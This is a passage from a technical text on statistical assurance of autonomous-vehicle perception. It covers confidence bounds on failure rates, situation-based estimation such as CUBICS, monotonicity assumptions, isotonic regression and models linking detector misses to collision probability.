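An average failure rate can hide a dangerous condition, so the assessor can compute a separate bound for each condition, such as each of the eight combinations of rain, darkness and roadworks. With 299 failure-free encounters in each combination, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate in any one of them is at most 1%. But all eight bounds may have to hold at once. If each independently had a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one was too low would be 34%.

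As with the 20 versions of the detector, the remedy is to divide the error allowance, which statisticians call the *Bonferroni correction*. Each of the eight bounds gets an allowance of 0.625%, which raises the number of encounters per combination from 299 to 505. The correction works even if the errors are related. With 100 combinations, each would need 757 encounters. The total would rise much faster, from 4,040 encounters to 75,700, mainly because there are more combinations to test.

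The assessor can then weight the bounds by the operational profile. Suppose the car fails in 2 of 4,000 encounters in dry weather and in 6 of 500 in heavy rain. With 97.5% confidence for each, the bounds are 0.18% and 2.59%. If heavy rain accounts for 5% of encounters, the overall bound is

0.95 × 0.18% + 0.05 × 2.59% ≈ 0.30%.

If the manufacturer later sells the car in a region where heavy rain accounts for 15% of encounters, the bound becomes 0.54%. The manufacturer does not need new tests as long as the rain and the roads are otherwise similar.

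This flexibility makes the overall bound looser. Suppose the eight combinations are equally common and the car completes all 4,040 encounters without a failure. The weighted bound is 1%, because it is calculated with all eight failure probabilities at their upper limits. Treating the encounters as a single sample gives an overall bound of 0.074%. Both bounds are correct, but the 0.074% bound holds only while the combinations remain equally common, and any one of them could still have a much higher failure probability. The 1% bound applies to each combination, so it holds for any mix of them.

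### Dividing the inputs into small cells

Even within one condition, a detector may handle some images much worse than others. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the space of possible inputs itself into small cells. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct labels, so that each cell should have only one correct answer.
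2. Estimate from the operational profile how often an input falls in each cell.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use, and add up the results.

The method also combines the uncertainty in these estimates into an upper bound on the failure probability. In the artificial two-dimensional problem mentioned earlier, which had 62,500 cells, the estimated failure probability was 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%.

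That bound is much too tight. The same network got 1.8% of the ordinary test examples wrong, almost four times the supposed upper limit. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness, meaning that its answers rarely change within a cell. But most cells contain no labelled example, and for these the method takes the network's majority answer as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there. This step assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which Dong and colleagues call a strong assumption.

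The arithmetic also seems to contain an error. The published results list a variance of 0.000004 for the estimate, which gives a standard deviation of 0.002. With that value, Dong and colleagues' formula would give an upper bound of about 0.88%. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

For camera images, there are far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues sample small neighbourhoods around images they have already collected. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and then docks by itself. The vehicle uses a YOLOv3 network to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues used a fault tree to trace how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. They then estimated the network's failure rate in randomly chosen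 neighbourhoods and weighted the results by the operational profile.

The estimate stabilised as the number of neighbourhoods grew. It was lower for a second network trained on deliberately misleading images, even though that network had a lower average precision (a standard detection score) on the ordinary test images, at 0.85 compared with 0.92. In a similar study with a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, this kind of training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall.

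The underwater study demonstrates the procedure but does not show that the vehicle is safe. Dong and colleagues wanted to base the safety target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found little data. The neighbourhoods also contain only slightly altered versions of existing images, so the estimate cannot account for objects or water conditions missing from those images.

### CUBICS

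CUBICS, the framework by Herd and colleagues, again uses conditions that people can name. Each combination of conditions, such as rain, low wind and daytime, is a *situation*, and the framework assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation. CUBICS is meant for field data, for example from a detector that runs in a car without controlling it.

For each situation, CUBICS keeps three numbers that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

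belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Before any tests, uncertainty is 1. The estimated success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. This is Beta updating in a different notation, and with a share of half it gives the same estimate as a flat prior. The uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it is not a confidence bound, although an assessor can compute one from the same counts.

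The system may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, CUBICS splits a failure between them, adding 0.8 to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's. It also combines the estimates for all situations into an overall estimate, weighting each by how often that situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues first tested the framework on simulated data with known failure rates. Combinations of rain, wind and time of day defined eight situations. The simulation ran for 5,000 cycles, and the estimates started from almost no prior knowledge. They approached the true rates in all eight situations but remained more uncertain for the rare ones. This confirms that the updates work when the assumptions hold. However, the true situation was always known in the simulation, so it did not test how the framework splits observations.

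The second study tested a real detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. Herd and colleagues trained the detector on 70,000 of the images and evaluated it on another 10,000, counting each labelled person as one test. The last column below adds a 95% upper bound on the miss rate, calculated from the same counts with a flat prior.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty | Upper bound on miss rate |
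|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 | 35% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 36% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 | 46% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 | 88% |

The pooled rate is close to the rate on clear days but gives almost no information about fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues conclude that this situation needs more testing or a restriction on use. The counts support a stronger conclusion. If the true detection rate there were 65.3%, the chance of detecting 5 or fewer of 22 people would be about 1 in 18,000. The result is very unlikely to be chance, even after a correction for comparing 15 situations (five kinds of weather at three times of day). However, this calculation assumes that the detections are independent, and some of the 22 people may appear in the same image. None of these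 figures is a failure probability per encounter, because they count every labelled person, including distant and partly hidden ones.

The overall estimate from CUBICS was 65.3%, the same as the pooled rate, as expected, because the weights came from the same images as the counts. The uncertainty was 21 times as high as in the pooled estimate, and for bicycles, cars and trucks it was 15 to 25 times as high. The extra uncertainty comes from the rarely observed situations and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. The overall estimate would differ from the pooled rate if the car's operational profile differed from the mix of images in BDD100K, but the study did not test such a case.

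Herd and colleagues also changed the prior from pessimistic to optimistic. The estimate for clear days moved by only 0.04 percentage points, while the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, a change of 6.7 points. They describe this as roughly 3%, which is the change in either direction from the neutral prior. The most extreme case, a truck on a foggy night, had a single observation, a miss. The plain detection rate would be 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is too high for anyone to rely on the estimate.

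Errors in identifying the situation are more serious. Herd and colleagues reassigned up to half of the clear-day results to other situations and found that the estimates there became too favourable. They conclude that such errors mostly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results were misclassified as fog at dawn or dusk, they would add about 42 observations to the existing 22. The estimated detection rate would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Splitting observations between situations has the same effect if the system gives every clear-day image a 1% probability of being foggy.

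CUBICS also weights old and new observations equally, so its estimates can lag if the detector's performance changes. A more basic limit is the number of situations. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, and the 24,650 labelled people in the BDD100K study would then average only 24 per situation. CUBICS estimates each situation's failure rate from its own data alone, so thousands of results from light fog would not narrow the estimate for clear air, even if the assessor had good reason to think clear air was easier.

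## Carrying test results from harder conditions to easier ones

An assessor who assumes monotonicity, meaning that a car performs at least as well in easier conditions as in harder ones, can count its tests in fog towards the bound on its failure rate in clear air. How much this helps depends on which conditions the tester chose, whether those conditions fully determine the outcome, and how many conditions vary at once.

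### Ranking the conditions

The assumption needs a ranking of conditions from easier to harder. Suppose conditions vary in visibility and road grip. One condition is at least as hard as another if neither its visibility nor its grip is better. Dense fog on ice is therefore harder than light mist on a dry road. Dense fog on a dry road and clear air on ice are unranked, because each is harder in one respect. Mathematicians call a ranking that allows unranked pairs a *partial order*.

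Write a ≽ b if condition a is at least as hard as condition b, and p(a) for the failure probability in condition a. The monotonicity assumption is then

if a ≽ b, then p(a) ≥ p(b).

It places no restriction on unranked pairs, and the failure probability does not have to rise at any particular rate. The probability may even stay the same from the easiest condition to the hardest.

Under this assumption, how much a single test shows depends on how much results vary under the same conditions. In a deterministic simulation, the same inputs always give the same result, so p(a) is either 0 or 1 and one test shows which. On a real road, the car may detect an obstacle in fog one day and miss a similar obstacle in equally dense fog the next, so one test shows little about p(a).

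### When the conditions fix the outcome

The method for fixed outcomes comes from structural engineering, where one run of a computer model can be slow and a heavier load does not make a structure safer. *Structural reliability under monotony* (de Rocquigny, 2009) proposed a family of monotonous reliability methods and compared them on a nuclear engineering model and a simple flood model. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints* (Bousquet, 2012) gave the approach a mathematical basis. The central rule is that if a test ends safely, every easier condition is also safe, and if a test ends in failure, every harder condition also fails.

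Suppose a simulated car approaches an obstacle at a fixed speed, and only the distance at which it first detects the obstacle and the grip of the road vary. The assessor rescales each to a number between 0 and 1 that gives its rank in actual use, so a value of 0.3 for detection distance means the distance is longer than in 30% of encounters. Larger numbers mean easier conditions. If distance and grip vary independently, each encounter is a uniformly random point in a unit square, and the failure probability p is the area of the region in which the car collides.

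The tester runs three simulations:

- The car stops safely at (0.3, 0.2). It must then also stop whenever the distance is at least 0.3 and the grip at least 0.2, a rectangle with an area of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The car stops safely at (0.1, 0.6). This clears a rectangle with an area of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, of which 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 lies inside the first rectangle.
- The car collides at (0.1, 0.1). It must then also collide whenever both numbers are at most 0.1, a square with an area of 0.01.

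The two safe tests together clear 0.56 + 0.36 − 0.28 = 0.64 of the square. The car can therefore collide in at most 0.36 of it, and it certainly collides in 0.01, so

0.01 ≤ p ≤ 0.36.

If the assumption, the simulator and the operational profile are all correct, p is certain to lie between these limits, so they are not confidence bounds. They are very wide because the three tests leave 35% of the square undecided. One undecided point is (0.2, 0.3), which has a shorter detection distance than one safe test and less grip than the other. A fourth test there would lower the upper limit to 0.33 if the car stopped, or raise the lower limit to 0.06 if it collided.

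As de Rocquigny points out, the assessor can recalculate the limits for a different operational profile without rerunning the simulator. Suppose the manufacturer wants to sell the car in a colder climate, where the worst 20% of grip values account for 40% of encounters. The decided regions stay the same, but their probabilities change. The cleared region now accounts for 48% of encounters and the failing region for 2%, so p lies between 0.02 and 0.52.

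### Choosing the next test

A test inside a decided region is wasted, because the assessor already knows the result. Bousquet therefore chooses the tests one at a time:

1. Test points along the diagonal from the hardest corner to the easiest, halving the remaining interval each time, until both limits are better than 0 and 1.
2. Draw a random point from the undecided region and run the simulation there.
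3. Add everything easier to the safe region if the run was safe, or everything harder to the failing region if it was not.
4. Recalculate both limits and return to step 2.

When only one condition varies, choosing tests from the undecided region narrows the gap between the two limits on the failure probability much faster than ordinary random testing. Moutoussamy (2015) calculated the average gap in *Contributions à l'analyse de fiabilité structurale*, a thesis written with the French electricity company EDF. If the true failure probability is 50%, the average gap is about 9.5 percentage points after twenty ordinary random tests, but at most 0.3 after twenty tests from the undecided region.

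The limits can remain far apart when several conditions vary, so Bousquet also derives an estimate of p between them. If L and U are the lower and upper limits before a test, and the test point is random within the undecided region, the test fails with probability (p − L) / (U − L). The estimate is L if the run is safe and U if it fails, which on average gives exactly p. In the example, L is 0.01 and U is 0.36. If p is 0.08, the next test fails with probability 0.07 / 0.35 = 20%, and the average estimate is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.08.

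Later tests deserve more weight because they start from narrower limits. The variance of one such estimate is (p − L)(U − p), compared with p(1 − p) for an ordinary random test. Here that is 0.0196 instead of 0.0736, so the next test is worth almost four ordinary ones. Bousquet's estimator is the weighted average of all the single-test estimates, where each weight is

1 / [(p − L)(U − p)].

The weights depend on the unknown p, so a computer searches for the value of p that, when used in the weights, makes the weighted average equal to p. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed results most probable. Bousquet proves that, under some technical conditions, this estimate has lower variance in long test series than the estimate from ordinary random testing.

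The size of the reduction varies widely. Bousquet's flood model calculates whether a river rises above a dyke. In one version, only the river's flow and the friction of its bed vary, and the flood probability is about 0.28%. In the other, the height of the river bed at each end also varies, and the probability is about 1%. The table shows averages from 100 repetitions, as percentages of the true flood probability.

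| Varying conditions | Runs | Standard deviation, ordinary random tests | Standard deviation, sequential tests | Gap between the limits, sequential tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 134% | 6% | 24% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.12% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 200 | 70% | 35% | 800% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 31% | 20% | 300% |

With 200 runs, the sequential method reduces the variance about 500-fold when two conditions vary, but only fourfold when four do. With four conditions, the 200-run estimate also averaged 1.25% instead of 1%, even with Bousquet's bias correction. The bias arises because the weights depend on the estimate. Moutoussamy avoids it by fixing the weights in advance. Either estimate can still fall below the true value, so only the upper limit is certain to be conservative for a safety claim.

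### When the outcome stays random

Perception tests seldom have fixed outcomes, because conditions such as visibility and distance do not fully determine the image. Two obstacles at the same distance in the same fog can differ in colour, shape and background. A car that collides in 10% of foggy encounters passes a single fog test 90% of the time, so passing one such test does not show that the car is safe in all easier conditions.

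Monotonicity still helps, because tests in harder conditions count towards the bound for an easier condition. Let p be the failure probability in clear air, and suppose the tester runs m independent tests in conditions at least as hard, with failure probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, each at least p. We can model test i as drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and failing if the number is below pᵢ. A hypothetical series of m clear-air tests can use the same random numbers, with each test failing only if its number is below p. Every failure in the clear-air series is also a failure in the real series, so the real series has at least as many failures.

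A Clopper–Pearson bound from the clear-air series would be at least p in at least 95% of repetitions. The bound increases with the number of failures, so the bound from the real series is at least as high and is also valid for p. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) prove this result in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, as part of a method for checking probability forecasts. When there are no failures, the result follows because the chance of a series without failures is (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₘ), which is at most (1 − p)^m.

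The same argument carries lower bounds from easier conditions to harder ones. Suppose the car fails in 20 of 100 encounters in light mist. With 95% confidence, its failure probability there is at least about 14%, and the assumption implies that the probability is at least as high in dense fog. The manufacturer can then exclude dense fog from the operational design domain without testing in it.

### Five levels of visibility

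Suppose the tester runs 100 encounters at each of five visibility levels and sees no failures. The assessor wants five upper bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence, so each gets an error allowance of 1%. Without the monotonicity assumption, each bound uses only the 100 tests at its own level and equals 1 − 0.01^(1/100), or 4.5%. With the assumption, each bound can also use the tests from all harder levels.

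| Visibility | Tests that count | Bound without the assumption | Bound with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 500 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Haze | 400 | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Light mist | 300 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Fog | 200 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Dense fog | 100 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The bound for dense fog does not improve, because dense fog is the hardest level. Without the assumption, the tester would need 500 encounters in clear air, 400 in haze, and so on down to 100 in dense fog to reach the same five bounds. That is 1,500 encounters in total, 1,000 more than with the assumption.

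If the aim is a low bound at every level, the assumption is more useful with all the tests in the hardest condition than with equal numbers at each level. If the tester had run all 500 encounters in dense fog without a failure, the bound would have been 0.6% at all five levels. The assessor would also not have to divide the error allowance, because there is only one statistical claim and the other four bounds follow from it. For a 1% bound at all five levels, 299 failure-free encounters in dense fog are enough. Bounding each level separately, with an error allowance of 1% each, takes 459 failure-free encounters per level, or 2,295 in total.

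Part of that difference comes from dividing the error allowance. An assessor who will make the 1% claim only if every level passes does not need to divide the allowance. If any level had a failure probability above 1%, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing its own 299 tests, so the whole series would also have less than a 5% chance of passing. This all-or-nothing plan takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 encounters without the monotonicity assumption, and the assumption saves 1,196 of them. However, a single failure at any level leaves the assessor with no claim.

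Sometimes no single condition is the hardest. A careful assessor might decline to rank dense fog against low sun in clear air. Under the all-or-nothing plan, the tester would then run 299 encounters in each condition, or 598 in total.

Another disadvantage of testing only in the hardest conditions is that it produces no results in easier ones, so testers could not tell from the test record if the ranking was wrong.

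### When the hardest condition fails often

An upper bound on the failure probability in clear air cannot be much lower than the failure probability in dense fog if it comes from fog tests alone. If the car collides in 5% of foggy encounters and 0.01% of clear ones, even unlimited fog testing can only show that its collision probability in clear air is at most about 5%.

Adding results from a bad condition can even make a bound worse. Suppose the car fails in 30 of the 100 encounters in dense fog and in none of the other 400. Pooling all 500 gives an upper bound of about 9% for clear air, twice the 4.5% from the 100 clear encounters alone. Pooling only the 400 encounters outside dense fog gives 1.1%. But if an assessor looks at the results before deciding which ones to leave out, they have several chances to find a favourable bound, and the probability that the bound they report is too low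 may exceed the allowed 1%.

Dimitriadis and colleagues solve this problem by allowing for every possible choice in advance. Their method calculates an upper and a lower bound from every range of consecutive levels, then keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound for each level. Five levels have 15 such ranges and therefore 30 bounds, so each bound gets an error allowance of 5% / 30, or about 0.17%. In the example, the upper bound for clear air becomes 1.6%. This is higher than 1.1%, but it is valid even though the assessor saw the results first. With no failures in the 500 encounters, the method would have given 1.3% for clear air and 6.2% for dense fog, instead of 0.9% and 4.5%.

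The allowance makes the bounds much wider when there are many levels. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' simulations, bounds with a nominal confidence of 95% covered the true curve more than 99.8% of the time whenever monotonicity held, so they were wider than necessary. The researchers recommend at least 5,000 observations. In their main application, they checked forecasts of low birth weight against a million births. Where the forecast was 5%, the bounds on the true probability were 4.6% and 6.7%.

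They also calculate a correction for small violations of monotonicity. Let γ be the largest amount by which the failure probability in an easier condition exceeds that in a harder one. Adding γ to each upper bound makes it valid again. If the car fails 0.5 percentage points more often in clear air than in dense fog, a 1% bound from fog tests supports only a 1.5% bound in clear air. This is a modest correction for a 1% target, but for a 0.01% target the assessor would need to know that any violation is smaller than 0.01 percentage points.

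### Bounding the average failure rate

Many safety claims concern the average failure probability in actual use, not the failure probability at each level. Monotonicity can help support these claims if the test set is harder than actual use, meaning that for every level, the share of tests at that level or harder is at least as large as the share of actual encounters. Moving encounters from easier to harder levels cannot lower the average failure probability, so an upper bound for the test mix is also an upper bound for actual use.

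For example, the 500 failure-free encounters were split evenly across five levels. Suppose that actual use is 60% clear air, 20% haze, 10% light mist, 7% fog and 3% dense fog. Dense fog then makes up 20% of the test set but 3% of use, fog and dense fog together make up 40% but 10% of use, and so on. Because the test set is harder at every step, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the average failure probability in use. The assessor need not know the exact profile, only that it is easier than the test mix. Weighting the five separate bounds by the profile would give 1.2% with the monotonicity assumption and 4.5% without it.

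If the tester can draw a representative sample of encounters from actual use, assuming monotonicity does not reduce the number of tests needed to bound the average failure probability. Five hundred failure-free encounters from such a sample also give a bound of 0.6%, with no assumption about which conditions are harder. Monotonicity cannot tighten this bound, because it allows the failure probability to be the same in all conditions. A car that fails in 0.6% of encounters in all weather satisfies the assumption and still has a 5% chance of passing all 500 tests.

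A harder test set also tends to produce more failures. The car in the earlier example fails 20 times as often in heavy rain as in dry weather, and it fails in about 2 of every 1,000 actual encounters overall. In a test set with equal numbers of dry and rainy encounters, it would fail in 10.5 of every 1,000. Without reweighting, the bound will therefore settle at about five times the true average failure rate, however many tests the tester runs.

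### Isotonic regression

An assessor may want a best estimate of the failure probability at each level as well as a bound. Observed failure rates often break the expected order by chance. *Isotonic regression* finds the estimates that minimise the sum of squared differences from the observed results while never falling from an easier level to a harder one. Several researchers developed the method independently in the 1950s, according to *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel, 2020).

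The standard procedure finds neighbouring levels whose rates are in the wrong order and replaces those rates with their shared average, repeating until no such neighbours remain. Here each level again has 100 encounters, but this time with some failures.

| | Clear air | Haze | Light mist | Fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 1% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| After pooling haze and light mist | 1% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3% | 12% |
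| After adding fog to the pool | 1% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% |

The first pooling creates a new violation, because 4.5% in light mist is higher than 3% in fog. The procedure therefore pools all three levels, which had 12 failures in 300 encounters. Pooling changes how the failures are distributed over the levels but not their total number.

A formula gives the same result directly. For light mist, it uses the average failure rate of every range of levels that contains light mist. The highest average is 4.5% among the ranges that end at light mist, 4% among those that end at fog, and 6% among those that end at dense fog. The estimate is the lowest of these three, 4%. Jordan and colleagues show that the same solution is optimal for a family of error measures, so the result does not depend on using squared differences. They also extend the formula to partial orders, in which some levels are not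 ranked against each other.

Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that n pass-or-fail results produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) different estimates. Even if the tester recorded visibility to the nearest metre, 500 encounters could yield no more than 56 different failure rates. The limit arises because each estimate is the average of a pooled block of zeros and ones. There are few different fractions with small denominators, so many different estimates require large blocks.

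Isotonic regression does not give a conservative estimate. If all 500 encounters pass, it estimates a failure probability of zero at every level, while the 95% bounds range from 0.9% to 4.5%. It can show where the failure rate rises, but a safety claim has to be based on the bounds.

### Why the saving shrinks with more conditions

The five visibility levels form a single ranked sequence, so every test in a harder level helps assess every easier one. When several conditions vary, most pairs of encounters are unranked. If d conditions vary independently, the chance that two random encounters are ranked is 2^(1 − d), which is 50% for two conditions, 12.5% for four and 0.2% for ten.

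In the fixed-outcome case, the limits become much wider as more conditions vary. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reports results for an artificial problem with a true failure probability of 0.5%. After 200 runs, the average gap between the limits was 28% of the failure probability with two varying conditions, 166% with three and 540% with four. The real engineering cases reviewed in Bousquet's earlier paper had at most four conditions.

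At some point, certain limits become worse than an ordinary confidence bound. Moutoussamy analyses the extreme case in which every random test has the same result. If all tests are safe, the average share of conditions that n tests leave undecided is approximately

(ln n)^(d − 1) / (n × (d − 1)!).

The exact averages after 1,000 tests are 0.1% for one varying condition, 0.7% for two, 2.9% for three and 7.6% for four. The zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% from the same 1,000 tests, for any number of conditions and without assuming monotonicity. A single safe test in the hardest corner would have cleared everything, but only for a system that never fails.

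Estimating separate failure probabilities also becomes harder as conditions are added. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows that with d conditions, where d is at least two, the average squared error of isotonic regression can fall as slowly as n^(−1/d) over n tests, apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the error takes about 4 times as many tests with two conditions, 16 with four and 1,024 with ten. No method that relies on monotonicity alone can do substantially better in the worst case. Han and colleagues assume bell-shaped measurement noise instead of pass-or-fail results, so these figures are only a guide for perception tests.

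As conditions are added, the sets of mutually unranked combinations grow faster than the ranked sequences. If each condition has ten levels, two conditions give 100 combinations. The longest ranked sequence contains 19 of them, and the largest set without any ranked pair contains 10. Three conditions give 1,000 combinations, with a longest sequence of 28 and a largest unranked set of 75. The failure probabilities in an unranked set can vary independently, so a test in one of those 75 combinations provides no information about the other 74.

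Random sampling can estimate the average outcome to a given accuracy with the same number of tests, however many conditions vary. *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions* (Kunsch, 2018) compares this with learning the outcome across all conditions, for fixed outcomes. If the tester chooses the test points by a fixed rule, the second task can require at least 2^(d − 1) tests for d conditions just to halve the initial error, which is 512 tests for ten conditions and more than 500,000 for twenty.

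The ten yes-or-no conditions from the discussion of CUBICS make 1,024 situations. A situation with five hard conditions can use tests only from the 32 situations that have those five, with or without others. If the tester spreads the tests evenly across all 1,024 situations, 97% of them do not count towards that situation's bound.

The tester could instead run 299 encounters with all ten hard conditions at once. If the car failed in none of them, this would still give a 1% bound for all 1,024 situations. But the car is likely to fail much more often in that combination than in normal use. Suppose it fails in 1 of every 100,000 encounters when no hard condition is present, and each hard condition doubles the failure probability. With all ten present, it fails in about 1% of encounters. If each hard condition occurs independently in 10% of encounters, the average failure probability in use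 is about 2.6 in 100,000, about 400 times lower than with all ten present.

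## From detection rates to the probability of a collision

An assessor may have only a few complete encounters but hundreds of thousands of labelled images. They can then measure how often the detector misses an obstacle in one image and calculate how often those misses end in a collision. This requires a model of how the car moves and brakes, because two detectors with the same miss rate can cause very different numbers of collisions.

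### Which misses matter

A miss matters more when the car has less distance left. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v from distance R and starts braking after a reaction time t. To stop in time, it needs a constant deceleration of

v² / (2(R − v·t)).

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop for an obstacle detected 100 metres away by braking gently, at 2.1 m/s². The required deceleration rises to 4.5 m/s² at 50 metres and 8.3 m/s² at 30 metres, which is close to the limit of about 10 m/s² on a dry road.

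*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the misses of three detectors on two public driving datasets with a version of this formula that allows for moving obstacles, and uses related measures for false alarms. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. On the nuScenes dataset, for example, the BEVFusion detector missed 3,865 cars for some period, but only 919 of these misses would have required braking at 4 m/s² or more. Even that number is too high, because the check for possible collisions ignored lanes, and about 90% of the critical misses involved cars outside the vehicle's path.

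The length of a miss alone also doesn't reliably indicate the risk of a collision. In one recording, BEVFusion missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but both vehicles were slowing down and the required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s². Much shorter gaps can be dangerous at highway speed. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes tests in which the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from the perception output. Gaps longer than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object.

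A detector can also cause a collision without missing anything. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a simulation in which the car detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every image but often failed to recognise that it was the same pedestrian as before. It could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the collision or brake. The calculations below cover only misses of a stationary obstacle.

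### The braking equations

The 2021 braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues moves the car forward in short time steps of length τ. If the car is at distance d with speed v and brakes with deceleration b, then one step later

new distance = d − τ·v, new speed = v − τ·b.

The controller decides how hard to brake from two quantities. The *time to collision* is d/v, the time until impact at the current speed. The *warning index* compares the distance to the obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop:

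warning index = (d − d_br) / (v·T_h), where d_br = v·T_s + u·v² / (2·a_max).

Here T_h is a human driver's reaction time, set to 2 seconds, and a_max is the car's maximum deceleration. T_s is the delay of the braking system, which the study treats as negligible, and u is a friction factor, set to 1. The warning index has a fixed threshold C₁, and the time to collision has a fixed threshold C₂.

| | Time to collision above C₂ | Time to collision at or below C₂ |
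|---|---|---|
| Warning index above C₁ | No braking | Light braking |
| Warning index at or below C₁ | Light braking | Full braking |

These rules apply only after a detection. The safety property is that d stays above 5 metres at every step.

Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 25 metres. With thresholds of C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2.5 seconds, the controller would start light braking at 65 metres and full braking at 50 metres. If the car has not begun to brake by 30 metres, it can no longer stop outside the 5-metre limit. Misses beyond 65 metres therefore have no effect on this car, but a run of misses from 65 to 30 metres, which lasts only 1.75 seconds, makes a collision unavoidable.

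### A three-step approach by hand

The calculation can be done by hand for a slower car that takes one image per second. The car drives at 10 m/s, has no filter, and brakes at 10 m/s² as soon as it detects an obstacle within 40 metres. It takes images at 38, 28, 18 and 8 metres from the obstacle. According to the braking equations, the car travels another 10 metres after a detection before its speed changes, and it stops at that point. A detection at 38, 28 or 18 metres therefore stops it in time, but a detection at 8 metres comes too late. The car collides only if it misses the obstacle in all of the first three images.

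Suppose the detector misses the obstacle 30% of the time at 38 metres, 20% at 28 metres and 10% at 18 metres. If the misses are independent, the collision probability is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%.

Now suppose that one miss makes the next more likely. After a miss at 38 metres, the detector misses at 28 metres with probability 50%, and after a detection with probability 7.1%. After a miss at 28 metres, it misses at 18 metres with probability 40%, and after a detection with probability 2.5%. The overall miss rates are still 30%, 20% and 10%, but the collision probability is now

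0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%.

The collision probability is ten times as high, even though the miss rate at each distance is unchanged. An assessor who knows nothing about the correlation can say only that the collision probability is at most 10%, the lowest of the three miss rates.

Even when misses are independent, a detector with a lower average miss rate can be more dangerous. Suppose testers record ten images at constant speed, from 98 metres down to 8. The first detector misses 60% of the time at the six distances beyond 40 metres, then 30%, 20% and 10% of the time at the next three, and never at 8 metres. Its average miss rate is 42%. A second detector misses 30% of the time at every distance. Its collision probability is 2.7%, compared with 0.6% for the first, because it is worse at the distances where the car has to brake.

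### How much history the model needs

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* explains why misses cluster. The chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so a detector that misses a dark car in shadow in one image is likely to miss it again in the next.

These lasting features can make long runs of misses far more common than they would be if misses were independent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash, so a crash takes 14 misses in a row. Suppose the detector misses 10% of the time on average, but 90% of obstacles are easy, with a miss rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with a miss rate of 82%. The table compares the true chance of 14 misses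 in a row with the chance given by three simpler models, each fitted to the same detector.

| Model of the misses | Chance of missing 14 given images in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Depends on the last outcome | 0.06% |
| Depends on the last three outcomes | 0.62% |
| True value, with easy and hard obstacles | 0.62% |

A model that uses only the last outcome underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. Using the last three outcomes is enough here because an easy obstacle almost never produces three misses in a row, so an obstacle missed three times in a row is almost certainly hard. If the two kinds of obstacle were more alike, the model would have to use more outcomes.

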